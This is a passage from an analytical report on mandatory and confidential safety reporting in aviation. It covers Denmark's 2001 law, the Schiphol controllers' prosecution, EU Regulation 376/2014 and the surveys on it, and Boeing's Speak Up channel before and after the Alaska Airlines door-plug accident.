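*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an ICAO conference, gives the authority's count of 3,617 reports across the whole industry in 2002. About 69 per cent concerned flight operations and 24 per cent air traffic control, and the rest concerned technical faults and airports. According to the authority, flight reports rose by more than 75 per cent under the new system.

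That percentage cannot refer to the 139 pilot reports of 1999, because the new flight category alone had roughly 2,500 reports in 2002, about 18 times as many. The authority must have used a broader earlier count as its baseline, which it does not give. The new system also replaced more than 20 kinds of report with four forms, and some of the old kinds, such as bird-strike reports, were already compulsory. It is safe to say that flight reporting rose considerably, but comparing 3,617 with 139 would greatly exaggerate the rise.

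Reporting stayed at the new level for over five years, longer than a burst of interest in a new scheme would have lasted. By 27 March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. The monthly total was lowest in December 2001, at 205, and highest in September 2003, at 444.

Nørbjerg's figures, which GAIN reproduces, cover only air traffic control. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Many of these reports also appear in the authority's total, so the two sets of figures cannot be added together.

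Some evidence suggests that the authority used the reports it received. Early reports showed aircraft entering runways without clearance, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign aimed at operators, flying clubs and training schools. It traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported cases of this kind in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The initial rise may simply reflect pilots' greater awareness after the campaign. The later fall is encouraging because total reporting held up over the same years.

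### What Naviair did alongside the law

Naviair's managers wrote to every controller to explain the system and commit themselves to it. They gave the incident investigators a full mandate to introduce it. In a long series of briefings, controllers asked whether the secrecy and immunity were real. The investigators could point to the Act, which is a stronger answer than a manager's assurance that a later manager can withdraw.

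Naviair also set up a new department with six investigators, most of whom still worked as controllers. Reports went into a locked compartment that only the investigators could open. They could give a reporter's name to management only if there was evidence of declining competence, gross negligence, or alcohol or drug abuse. The operators in Dekker and Laursen's study had responded well to a similar arrangement.

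For every loss of separation, investigators collected radar and voice recordings, interviewed the controllers and produced recommendations within ten weeks. They contacted the person who reported the incident when the report was filed and again when the investigation ended. Groups of controllers met twice a year to discuss reported events, with replays of the radar picture where possible, and a safety letter went out four times a year. Naviair also began meeting airline safety officers twice a year, because many of the hazards came from misunderstandings between controllers and pilots. Nørbjerg warned that without useful feedback, staff would see reporting as "paper-pushing". He was describing his own department's work, but the arrangements are specific enough for another organisation to copy.

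### How much the duty to report could explain

The duty to report could explain most of the increase from 15 reports to 980. Controllers now had to report departures from clearances and procedures, failures of radar and communications, and other events that had seldom reached the authority before. Losses of separation made up at most 50 of the 980. A large increase was likely once the authority listed the other events, supplied a form and made it an offence not to report them.

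Losses of separation are a better test of the protections, because controllers' conditions of service already required them to notify accident investigators of accidents and incidents, presumably including the most serious losses of separation. Reports of these losses still roughly tripled when the law introduced immunity and secrecy. The evidence is modest, because it covers only a few dozen events in a single year, when controllers were also hearing a great deal about reporting.

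The authority expected that a duty to report, without protection for those who did, would bring in only the events that someone else was likely to report anyway. A pilot who enters the wrong data and corrects it is often the only person who knows, so the threat of prosecution for not reporting is unlikely to make her report it. This reasoning applies less well to controllers, because the pilots involved can also report a loss of separation and the radar records it. The duty may therefore have worked better for controllers than for pilots.

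Experience elsewhere in Europe also suggests that people report more when the law protects them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management agency, decided in 1999 that its member states must introduce systems for reporting errors and faults in air traffic services. Several years later, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol bemoans reluctance of staff to report lapses*, its safety staff still thought reporting was too low to reflect reality. They blamed the many states whose laws did not protect people who reported, and named Denmark as a country that had changed its law. However, Eurocontrol was campaigning for such protection, and the article gives no figures by country.

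Flemming Hansen, a later minister, told parliament that an official review had found the system working as intended. The duty, the immunity, the secrecy and Naviair's investigators all arrived within about a year, so neither the review's finding nor the counts can separate their effects.

### The prosecution at Schiphol

Events in the Netherlands contrast with those in Denmark. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and stopped in time. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an assistant controller without a ground radar screen had misjudged the position of the tow. A trainee, whose coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, then cleared the Delta flight for take-off. The button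 labels on a new control panel for the runway stop lights were ambiguous. The air traffic control provider, LVNL, made 23 recommendations, all on matters such as equipment, staffing and procedures.

The aviation prosecutor nevertheless charged all three with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and gave the other two a choice between a fine of about 450 US dollars and 20 days in jail. On appeal in 2002, a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

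SKYbrary reports that the number of incident reports from controllers fell by half during the proceedings. Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, gives a similar figure in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), but applies it to the serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself. He recalls controllers saying, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket." Eurocontrol also cited a 50 per cent fall, and LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, told Moxon of *Flight International* after the verdict that the company was still suffering. The three accounts of the decline don't include the underlying counts, and all may go back to one estimate by LVNL. Still, reporting fell by a similar amount in Denmark after 1997, where publicity rather than prosecution triggered the drop.

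Astrid Nienhuis, the prosecutor, defends the case. She says LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out of the tower, and calls the prosecution "the solid start of Just Culture". Ideally, she thought, the company and the regulator would handle events so thoroughly that prosecutors had nothing left to do. Something close to this developed. LVNL now contacts the prosecution service itself after a serious event, and prosecutors wait for the results of its internal investigation. It also posts events on its website, which Brüggen says makes them less interesting to the media. LVNL found that it could publish events itself once controllers had less reason to fear prosecution, whereas Denmark had responded to unwanted publicity with secrecy.

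## EU Regulation 376/2014 and the protection of people who report

Denmark's 2001 Act restrained the authorities but did not mention employers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) restrains both, and has applied since November 2015 to airlines, maintenance companies, airports, ground handlers and air traffic control. It obliges staff to report dangerous events, limits what employers and states may do with the reports, and defines just culture in law. Surveys since then suggest that people can work under a written just culture policy and still withhold information.

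### Who reports, and to whom

Pilots, mechanics, controllers, ground handlers and several other groups must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours. They usually report to their own employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Companies and states must also run voluntary systems for anything else that someone regards as a hazard. A company that finds a risk must send the authority any preliminary analysis within 30 days and, where required, a final one within about three months. It must also regularly tell its staff what it has done in response to events.

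American pilots can report to NASA, but European mechanics report first to their employer, which can dismiss them. Each company must therefore appoint people to handle reports independently. In the preamble, the European Union suggests clearly separating their department from the rest of the company, but the Regulation does not require this.

### The legal definition and Article 15

Article 2 defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff and others for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Some conduct fits neither description. An experienced mechanic who forgets a step he has performed many times has arguably fallen below his training, yet few people would call that gross negligence. Article 16 would protect him, because it removes protection only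 for much more serious conduct.

Article 15 bars states, EASA and companies from using information about a reported event to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. If the mechanic reports that he left an oil filter cover loose, his airline can use his account to redesign night-shift inspections, but not to decide whose contract to renew. It could presumably still retrain him, since retraining serves safety.

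### Article 16, paragraph by paragraph

The first four paragraphs protect people's identities. The staff who handle reports may share the mechanic's name with colleagues only when absolutely necessary for an investigation. Neither the national authority nor EASA may record names or other personal details in its database. Under paragraph 5, states and EASA may still take any action that safety requires.

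Paragraph 6 bars a member state from starting proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that it knows about only because someone reported it. The state's criminal law can override this protection, because paragraph 6 applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". The protection also would not apply if an inspector had already found the loose cover, but paragraph 7 would still stop anyone from using the mechanic's report against him in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The American waiver is broader than paragraph 6 in one respect, since a pilot can claim it even when the FAA learned of her mistake from someone else.

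Paragraphs 6 to 8 allow states to give people more protection. States can extend the ban on using reports as evidence to civil and criminal cases, or apply the limit on proceedings without its exceptions. The Danish government proposed in 2020 to narrow the immunity in its older law to match the EU rules, but the Regulation would have let Denmark keep that law.

Paragraph 9 forbids employers to subject employees or contractors to "any prejudice" on the basis of information in a report, whether they filed the report or are mentioned in it. If a colleague reports the loose cover, the airline may not punish the colleague or the mechanic on that basis. Since 1979, the American waiver has protected only the person who files. A simple non-retaliation provision would protect the colleague for speaking up, but not the mechanic for his error. According to the preamble, though, anyone who deliberately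 fails to report an event they had a duty to report, including the mechanic, should lose protection and face penalties.

Paragraph 10 contains the two exceptions, which apply to paragraphs 6, 7 and 9 alike:

- The person committed wilful misconduct.
- The person showed a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety.

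A forgotten filter cover clearly falls outside both exceptions. Forging a colleague's initials to hide a missed inspection probably counts as wilful misconduct. The exceptions are harder to apply to a mechanic who skips the inspection because everyone on his shift does. He knows he is breaking a rule. Marx would recommend coaching him, but the Regulation does not define wilful misconduct, so his employer has to decide, at least initially, whether this qualifies.

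Under paragraph 11, every organisation must consult its staff representatives and then adopt internal rules that describe how it guarantees just culture, especially the protection in paragraph 9. This gives employees a say before a case arises, as Reason wanted. But the organisation only has to consult the representatives, so management can adopt rules that they oppose.

In the *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration* of October 2015, sixteen European and international associations, including employers' groups and unions, agreed on what companies' just culture rules should contain. Its 15 principles start from the presumption that staff act in the interest of safety. Companies should look at the system before the individual, judge conduct in light of the person's training and experience and not by the outcome, and state who decides whether behaviour was unacceptable, and how. They should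 also support employees who face outside proceedings over an event. The signatories accepted that publishing rules is not enough, and recommended that each company compare its rules with what its staff believe about them. The declaration is not legally binding and does not affect the courts.

Under paragraph 12, each state must designate a body to implement paragraphs 6, 9 and 11. A mechanic who thinks his airline punished him over a report can complain to that body, and nobody may penalise him for complaining. He may also inform the European Commission. The body may not have the power to punish the airline, but where appropriate it must advise the relevant authorities on remedies or penalties. This channel exists alongside the EU's general whistleblower law. Paragraph 13 requires states to report to the Commission on these arrangements every five years, starting in May 2019.

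### The Commission's review after five years

The number of reports rose after the Regulation took effect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) lists just over 200,000 reports in the central European database for 2015 and 291,458 for 2019. The cumulative total grew from 1,125,264 at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019. These figures imply an average of about 310,000 reports a year from 2016 to 2018. Either annual reporting peaked before 2019 or states were also uploading older reports.

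It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from greater trust, because most states did not separate mandatory from voluntary reports in their databases. A company could also add to the total by setting up its first reporting system, which the previous EU directive had not required companies to have. Denmark's figures have a similar problem.

The Commission also found that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation came into force, while a model of what would have happened without it predicted no such fall. But the Commission could not separate the effect of reporting from other influences on safety, and concluded only that the Regulation had probably contributed to some extent.

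Just culture proved the hardest part of the regulation to implement. The Commission found that 11 member states had failed to designate the body that paragraph 12 requires, and called this the most significant shortcoming. It opened infringement cases, sending ten letters of formal notice and one reasoned opinion, a more advanced stage. By late 2020 it had closed only the case with the reasoned opinion, after that state showed it had a body with the necessary powers. The Commission also questioned other states that claimed to have a body but might not have given it enough authority.

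A mechanic in one of those 11 states had the same legal rights as a mechanic elsewhere, but no designated body to complain to. The Commission does not explain why so many states fell short. Part of the reason is probably that they already had reporting systems under the earlier directive, whereas paragraph 12 required something new, a public body that would take employees' complaints seriously and could question an airline about its discipline. Compliance is also harder to check from outside. The Commission can count reports in a database, but it could not establish whether every company had adopted internal rules, let alone whether managers followed them.

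The Commission also found that, even with names removed, readers could sometimes work out who was involved from the circumstances, especially in small companies. Denmark had foreseen this problem in 2000 and responded by keeping entire reports secret.

### What controllers, pilots and engineers say

Eurocontrol began measuring safety culture among air traffic staff years before the Regulation. Tom Reader, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, helped develop its questionnaire, which covers incident reporting, communication, resources, collaboration and the commitment of managers and colleagues. Between 2011 and 2013, 5,176 controllers and 1,230 managers in 17 countries completed it. Because the survey predates the Regulation, it provides a baseline but cannot show the Regulation's effect. Further research with 13,000 employees found that safety culture depends partly on national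 attitudes to uncertainty and to challenging authority, which managers cannot easily change. Managers can apparently change some other things, since one large organisation told Eurocontrol that incident reporting had risen by 80 per cent after it took part in the programme.

LSE researchers then adapted the questionnaire for pilots. *Cultural Assessment* (Werfelman, 2017) reports the results from 7,239 pilots, about 14 per cent of Europe's total. The pilots answered in January 2016, according to The Conversation's *Survey shows tired airline pilots scared of sleepwalking their way to disaster*, only two months after the Regulation began to apply. The results suggest that willingness to raise a concern can coexist with considerable distrust. Some 94 per cent said their colleagues were committed to safety, and 79 per cent would speak to their manager if an unsafe situation were developing.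 But 38 per cent disagreed that pilots had a high degree of trust in management over safety, and fewer than 20 per cent believed their employer cared about their well-being.

Pilots who also held management posts had a more favourable view than other pilots. Werfelman reports a similar gap in a much smaller survey of regional airlines, in which 35 chief executives and other accountable managers averaged 79 per cent confidence in their safety management, while 15 safety managers averaged 61 per cent. An executive who signs a just culture policy may therefore be a poor judge of whether it works.

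*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* is the closest thing to a test of the legal definition. It compares 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier sample in Australia, where the law did not define just culture in this way. In Europe 84 per cent trusted their airline's just culture, against 57 per cent in Australia. Some 33 per cent of the European pilots and 53 per cent of the Australians said they had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it. The study does not show whether the law caused these differences, because the two groups also differed in their airlines, unions and national habits, and answered at different times.

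The gap between policy and practice is clearest among maintenance engineers. *Procedural justice for all* (Woodlock, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 187 engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal who were licensed to certify aircraft as fit to return to service. Between 80 and 90 per cent in each country said their employer had an official just culture policy. Yet 34 per cent of the engineers in Portugal said they never used the reporting system, compared with 3 per cent in the two Nordic countries. In Portugal, 20 per cent used their employer's system occasionally or frequently, compared with 47.5 per cent in Sweden and 72 per cent in Norway.

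Among the Portuguese engineers, 87 per cent thought their colleagues saw the EU reporting rules as good for safety, a higher share than in either Nordic country. But they were five and a half times as likely as the Swedes to worry about legal accountability when they submitted a report. Fear is therefore a plausible explanation for their silence, though Woodlock modelled what predicted support for the rules, not what predicted reporting. The samples are also small. Portugal's had 61 engineers, so the 34 per cent amounts to about 21 people, and only 19 per cent of those who received the survey responded.

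Engineers in all three countries ranked a professional duty to uphold safety as their first reason for reporting, the legal obligation second and fear of the consequences of not reporting last. If they are right about their own motives, the Regulation's duty to report matters less than its drafters may have thought, and its protections matter mainly because they remove an obstacle for people who already want to report.

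Ignorance of the rules may be another obstacle. About 10 per cent of the Swedish and Portuguese engineers did not know whether their employer had a just culture policy. For *Just Culture, a misunderstood "success"*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines about their reporting obligations. The captains generally liked the idea of just culture, but the thesis concludes that it has yet to reach its full potential, particularly in reporting, and that airlines should explain it better. This small qualitative study can suggest a problem but cannot show how common it is.

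### Insecure contracts and tired crews

Paragraph 9 covers contractors on the same terms as employees. If a self-employed pilot reports that her roster has left her dangerously tired, the airline must not penalise her for it. But if it later offers her fewer flights, it may not have to give a reason, and she would struggle to show that the report was the cause. A permanent employee facing dismissal would at least have a specific decision to challenge.

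About 11 per cent of the pilots in the LSE survey had what the researchers called atypical contracts, including self-employment, temporary and zero-hours contracts, and schemes in which pilots pay to fly. *No More Alternative Truths*, a summary of the survey, describes them as less confident that people who report are treated fairly and less satisfied with the confidentiality of reports. Pilots at low-cost and cargo airlines gave similar answers.

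The figures on how comfortable pilots felt filing fatigue reports are inconsistent. According to Werfelman, 24 per cent of all the pilots felt comfortable filing one. The summary gives 41.7 per cent for pilots on atypical contracts, yet describes that group as less comfortable than others. The 24 per cent may be the share who felt uncomfortable. The finding that pilots on atypical contracts were less comfortable is more reliable than either percentage.

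A newer Ghent University study, *UGent 2.0* (Jorens and Valcke, 2025), surveyed 2,869 cabin crew as well as 4,092 pilots in autumn 2024. Of those who answered a question about fatigue, 20.8 per cent said they always reported it, 47.8 per cent sometimes and 26.6 per cent never. The share who said never was 35.1 per cent among cabin crew and 21.6 per cent among pilots. Crew on atypical contracts appeared less likely to report safety issues, partly because they had more to fear. They were also less likely to know where in their company to take a problem with their own well-being (28 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of other crew).

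Jorens and Valcke also found that 58.6 per cent of respondents rated their employer's safety climate below the study's danger threshold, up from 53.3 per cent in a smaller survey in 2021. The threshold is strict, since someone who agreed with ten of the eleven favourable statements and was neutral about the last would still fall below it.

The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), a union body that helped with the study, draws stronger conclusions. Its *New EU study warns* (2025) reports that contract type affects how free four in ten crew feel to put safety first, for example by saying they are too ill or tired to fly, and that up to 45 per cent avoid reporting fatigue or health problems out of fear for their careers. Unions distributed much of the survey, and people with grievances may have been keener to answer, so these percentages may not hold for European crew as a whole. Jorens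 and Valcke describe the results as a snapshot.

EASA (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in June 2026. Consultants combined surveys with operational data and occurrence reports from the central database, and the agency found no major safety concern and no systemic causal link between working conditions and adverse safety outcomes. The study also raised the concern that some staff on flexible contracts may be less willing to report fatigue formally, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*.

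The second finding weakens the first. If insecure crews report less, their airlines will look safer in a database of reports than they are. EASA also used other sources, and accidents are much harder to hide than tiredness, but fatal accidents are too rare in Europe to reveal a modest difference between contracts. The lack of a proven link is therefore weak evidence that insecure employment does no harm, and it does little to show whether insecure staff can report safely. EASA plans to put more emphasis on strengthening reporting culture.

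### What the Regulation leaves to criminal courts

The Regulation protects people least against criminal prosecution, although its preamble recognises that fear of self-incrimination and prosecution may keep them from reporting. National criminal law can override the limit on state proceedings in paragraph 6. The ban in paragraph 7 on using a report against someone covers criminal trials only if a member state chooses to extend it. Injured passengers and other third parties can still sue under national law. Article 15 forbids states from using reports to attribute blame, but it also requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how to balance safety against the administration of justice, which implies that this prohibition will not settle every case.

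After an accident, prosecutors may not need the report, because they can use wreckage, recordings and witnesses. A Greek court convicted a maintenance engineer and three others, including the airline's chief pilot, of manslaughter by negligence over the 2005 crash of Helios Airways Flight 522, which killed 121 people. Woodlock recounts that the engineer won his appeal after an eight-year legal battle. The crash predates the Regulation, but paragraph 6 would largely not cover a similar case today, because the state would know about the accident without anyone's report.

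One objection is that the Regulation creates expectations that courts need not honour. An engineer may learn at work that European law now guarantees a just culture, in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. If she reports an honest mistake and a prosecutor opens a case against her, the prosecutor must follow the national criminal code, which may punish ordinary negligence, rather than her employer's internal rules. She is then worse off than if she had never trusted the promise, and colleagues who watch her trial may stop reporting. Woodlock adds that the definition of just culture may strengthen deterrence, since it names conduct that the law will not tolerate. Woodlock also says that failing to make a mandatory report may now lead to criminal proceedings in some countries.

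The EU can partly and reasonably defend the Regulation's lack of immunity from criminal prosecution. The preamble states this limit openly, and an immunity that bound every criminal court would also have protected people whose negligence killed someone. Most reports concern events that harmed nobody. In those cases the most likely threats are a warning from a manager or a suspended licence, and the Regulation addresses both. However, the controllers at Schiphol faced prosecution over a near miss in which nobody was hurt, so an engineer cannot be sure that a harmless mistake will not lead to prosecution.

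The risk varies by country. Dutch prosecutors have shown restraint since the Schiphol case, which is the kind of cooperation Article 15 provides for, and this may give a Dutch controller better reason to report than the Regulation alone would. But prosecutors could change their practice, and it gives her no right that she could rely on at trial.

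## Boeing's Speak Up channel and reporting under commercial pressure

By 2022 Boeing had a safety management system that the FAA had accepted, an online channel for confidential reports, and a policy that promised a just culture. It was also trying to build more 737 MAX airliners after several lean years, in competition with Airbus. Two outside investigations have since found that some staff distrusted the reporting channel, and that some reports reached Boeing but did not lead to a repair in time.

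### How Boeing came to have a reporting channel

Boeing was slow to see the need for a formal safety management system. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 what they thought of such systems, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected little benefit for itself. In 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification lapses.

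Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing's board then set up a permanent safety committee, and in 2019 the company launched Speak Up, a website where employees could report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, ethics or production quality. Boeing also adopted Reason's components of a safety culture, including just culture and reporting culture, as its model.

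In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety management. A panel of experts from government and the aviation industry began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

### What the expert panel found

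The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with staff at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

The evidence has limits. The panel rarely says how many people held a view, and a confidentiality agreement kept Boeing's documents out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which seems more likely to have made them guarded than prone to exaggerate.

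Boeing's written procedures matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Most of the employees it interviewed had little working knowledge of just culture or reporting culture. Boeing had written its manuals to satisfy regulators, and kept changing them. The only explanation given for one revision of the main manual was "Major Rewrite". The company tracked how many people completed the training but not whether they understood it, and staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that the system would last.

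The panel also looked at executive pay. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual bonus for 2022, a small share for what Boeing's policy then called its "top priority". Executives also had to complete safety training under a separate long-term scheme.

### Where a report went

A mechanic on the 737 line who notices colleagues removing parts without the required paperwork can tell his manager, use Speak Up or file an ethics report. Boeing's main safety document named Speak Up as a preferred route, but employees told the panel that they did not know which system to use or when. They preferred to talk to their managers instead, and many doubted that Speak Up reports would stay anonymous.

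The panel learned that a manager who decided pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate reports from within his own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to report for this reason. The mechanic's complaint about paperwork, for example, could go to the person who had allowed the shortcut and would write his next appraisal. At Naviair, by contrast, only the investigators could open the box that held controllers' reports.

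If the mechanic spoke to his manager instead, his report might not reach the safety management system, because managers did not consistently enter such reports. The panel could not establish whether anyone resolved them systematically. Three managers could each hear the same complaint without anyone noticing a pattern. People who used the formal channels also did not consistently learn what had happened to their reports.

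Boeing's description of the channel may have added to the distrust. Boeing presented Speak Up as confidential in 2019 and now calls it "confidential and anonymous". An employee who expects anonymity may feel betrayed to learn that an investigator knows their name. The panel asked Boeing to improve the channel's anonymity and explain it better.

### Engineers who work for Boeing and act for the FAA

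More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing when they do this, but Boeing pays them. An engineer who rejects a test result may delay a delivery, and she depends on Boeing for her next pay rise.

Boeing tried to address this conflict by moving these engineers under separate supervisors and, in 2022, appointing an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in salary decisions and furlough rankings. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Others said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for.

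Retaliation is much harder to police when it takes the form of a slightly lower place in a furlough ranking than when it is a dismissal, because managers have to rank people anyway and can nearly always give another reason for the ranking.

### The reports that preceded the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel finished, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an exit door. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts that should have held the plug down had been missing since the aircraft left the factory.

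In September 2023, workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug so that a supplier's staff could replace damaged rivets. Boeing's instructions required a "removal record", which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without its bolts during a shift when none of the door team was at work. The team's most experienced member, who usually handled plugs, was on leave.

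The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing knew they caused trouble. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about them, some perhaps after the accident, and 10 were still under investigation when that period ended. Experienced workers also used Speak Up to warn that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing started a risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, three months before somebody left out the bolts, and had another on training under way, but it had completed neither when the plug blew out.

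*Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off* (Burg, 2025) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy listed "employee speak-up reports" among the places where the problems had already come to light. Boeing had responded over the years by revising the instructions 11 times and sending alerts reminding staff to follow them. In Reason's terms, the learning culture failed here at least as clearly as the reporting culture did.

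Boeing itself had a form of limited immunity, because the FAA forgoes enforcement when a manufacturer promptly discloses and corrects an apparent violation. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing made nine disclosures involving these instructions. Finlayson and Ims had suggested something similar for nuclear companies, but Boeing's disclosures show that a company can use such a scheme repeatedly and still not fix the underlying fault.

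The NTSB's evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected staffing more than workers' willingness to report problems. Boeing built about 52 of these aircraft a month before 2018, fewer than 10 at the low point of the pandemic, and 30 to 38 before the accident. It hired quickly to restore production, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. One vice president estimated that the share of employees with over ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 per cent in a decade. The head of quality knew of no risk assessment of that change. Several production workers mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it undue, and none said that anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities.

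### Why nobody said who had closed the plug

The NTSB interviewed 17 people from the 737 production line and took statements from others. None said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, or why there was no record. They may have been telling the truth, but the NTSB also observed that anyone who knew more would hardly feel comfortable saying so if they feared reprisal.

A few interviewees feared reprisal. One manager was afraid of retaliation for reporting problems. A door team leader did not trust the reporting systems to be anonymous, and felt that he faced reprisal as Boeing tried to find out who had opened the door plug. Most of the others said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, though few had ever used the formal channels.

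Boeing's own conduct may have made it harder for workers to speak frankly. In June 2024 its head of quality told journalists that the company knew the "move crew", who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the plug. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to new investigative information because the briefing had broken its rules. At an NTSB hearing that August, she accepted that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug. The loss of access may have mattered less to workers on the line than seeing an executive publicly attribute a near-disaster to a group of colleagues before the evidence supported it.

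The NTSB had planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024. The machinists' union went on strike about two weeks before the survey was due to start. The strike lasted seven weeks, and the NTSB then cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture from the few interviews it had conducted, and recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to do so.

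### What Boeing changed, and how many people now report

Boeing responded to the expert panel with reforms meant to let employees speak up "without concerns of retaliation". Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes each as complete or substantially under way. The company no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who filed it, and it has given confidentiality training to the people who handle reports. Employees can track their reports on a private dashboard. These changes address the panel's complaints about investigators and feedback fairly directly, although the rule about direct managers does not settle whether someone higher in the same management chain may investigate.

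Reporting rose by more than 500 per cent in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). Lisa Fahl, a Boeing vice president, said those two months had brought in as many reports as all of 2023, according to SupplyChainBrain (2024). For 2024 as a whole the increase was 220 per cent, and in a later update Boeing put the 2025 level at nearly four times that of 2023.

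Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* (2025) points out that Boeing gave the percentage increase for 2024 without the number of reports. The percentages still show how reporting changed over time. If Boeing received 100 reports in 2023, or about 8 a month, they imply about 50 a month in January and February 2024, 22 a month for the rest of that year, and up to 33 a month in 2025. The partial recovery in 2025 is more encouraging than the surge in early 2024, because the shock of the accident explains it less well.

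Boeing attributes the growth in Speak Up reports to trust, and Fahl attributes it to the company's constant encouragement. Some of the growth may come from staff using Speak Up to report problems they used to tell their managers about. This makes the problems easier to track but does not mean that Boeing is hearing about more of them. The totals also combine concern reports with any error reports, so they cannot show whether mechanics have become more willing to admit their own mistakes.

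The evidence is better for the engineers who act for the FAA, because an outside company surveys them under FAA oversight. The share who reported interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. About two-thirds of the roughly 900 engineers answered in 2024, so the last figure represents about 50 people. Some of those who did not answer may have feared the consequences of doing so. Boeing reports that the improvement since 2022 was statistically significant by 2025.

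Boeing also revised the removal instructions, introduced documented on-the-job training for the door team, and stopped moving unfinished aircraft along the line unless staff had first assessed the risk. Boeing and the FAA chose six indicators of production health, including rework hours and supplier shortages, but none of them measures whether people report problems or fear reprisal for doing so.

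### How the FAA and the NTSB judged the changes

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and promised to track each one. In June 2025 the agency said it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing" and would continue until the company had fixed its "systemic production-quality issues" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That statement is about manufacturing, not whether employees now feel safe to report.

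The FAA also temporarily capped 737 MAX production at Renton at 38 aircraft a month, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. The cap, a measure that no reporting policy contains, limited how far Boeing could put output ahead of repairs. Boeing told WBHM that it regretted the accident and was still working to strengthen safety and quality.

The NTSB said Boeing's safety management system was "immature" during the two years before the company built the aircraft, and faulted the FAA for never formally overseeing the system. NTSB member Michael Graham thought Boeing was clearly working to improve safety culture across its airliner business. Another member, J. Todd Inman, believed the company wanted to improve but noted that it had been developing the system for over ten years.

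### What AIR21 offers a Boeing employee

After the accident, the FAA encouraged people to bring complaints to its own hotline. If Boeing retaliates against an employee for doing so or for reporting inside the company, the employee can invoke AIR21 (49 U.S.C. 42121), a whistleblower law Congress passed in 2000. The law covered airlines, their contractors and their subcontractors, according to OSHA (2003), the Labor Department agency that investigates AIR21 complaints. It now also protects employees of companies that hold certain FAA certificates, including those manufacturers need, according to the law firm Zuckerman Law.

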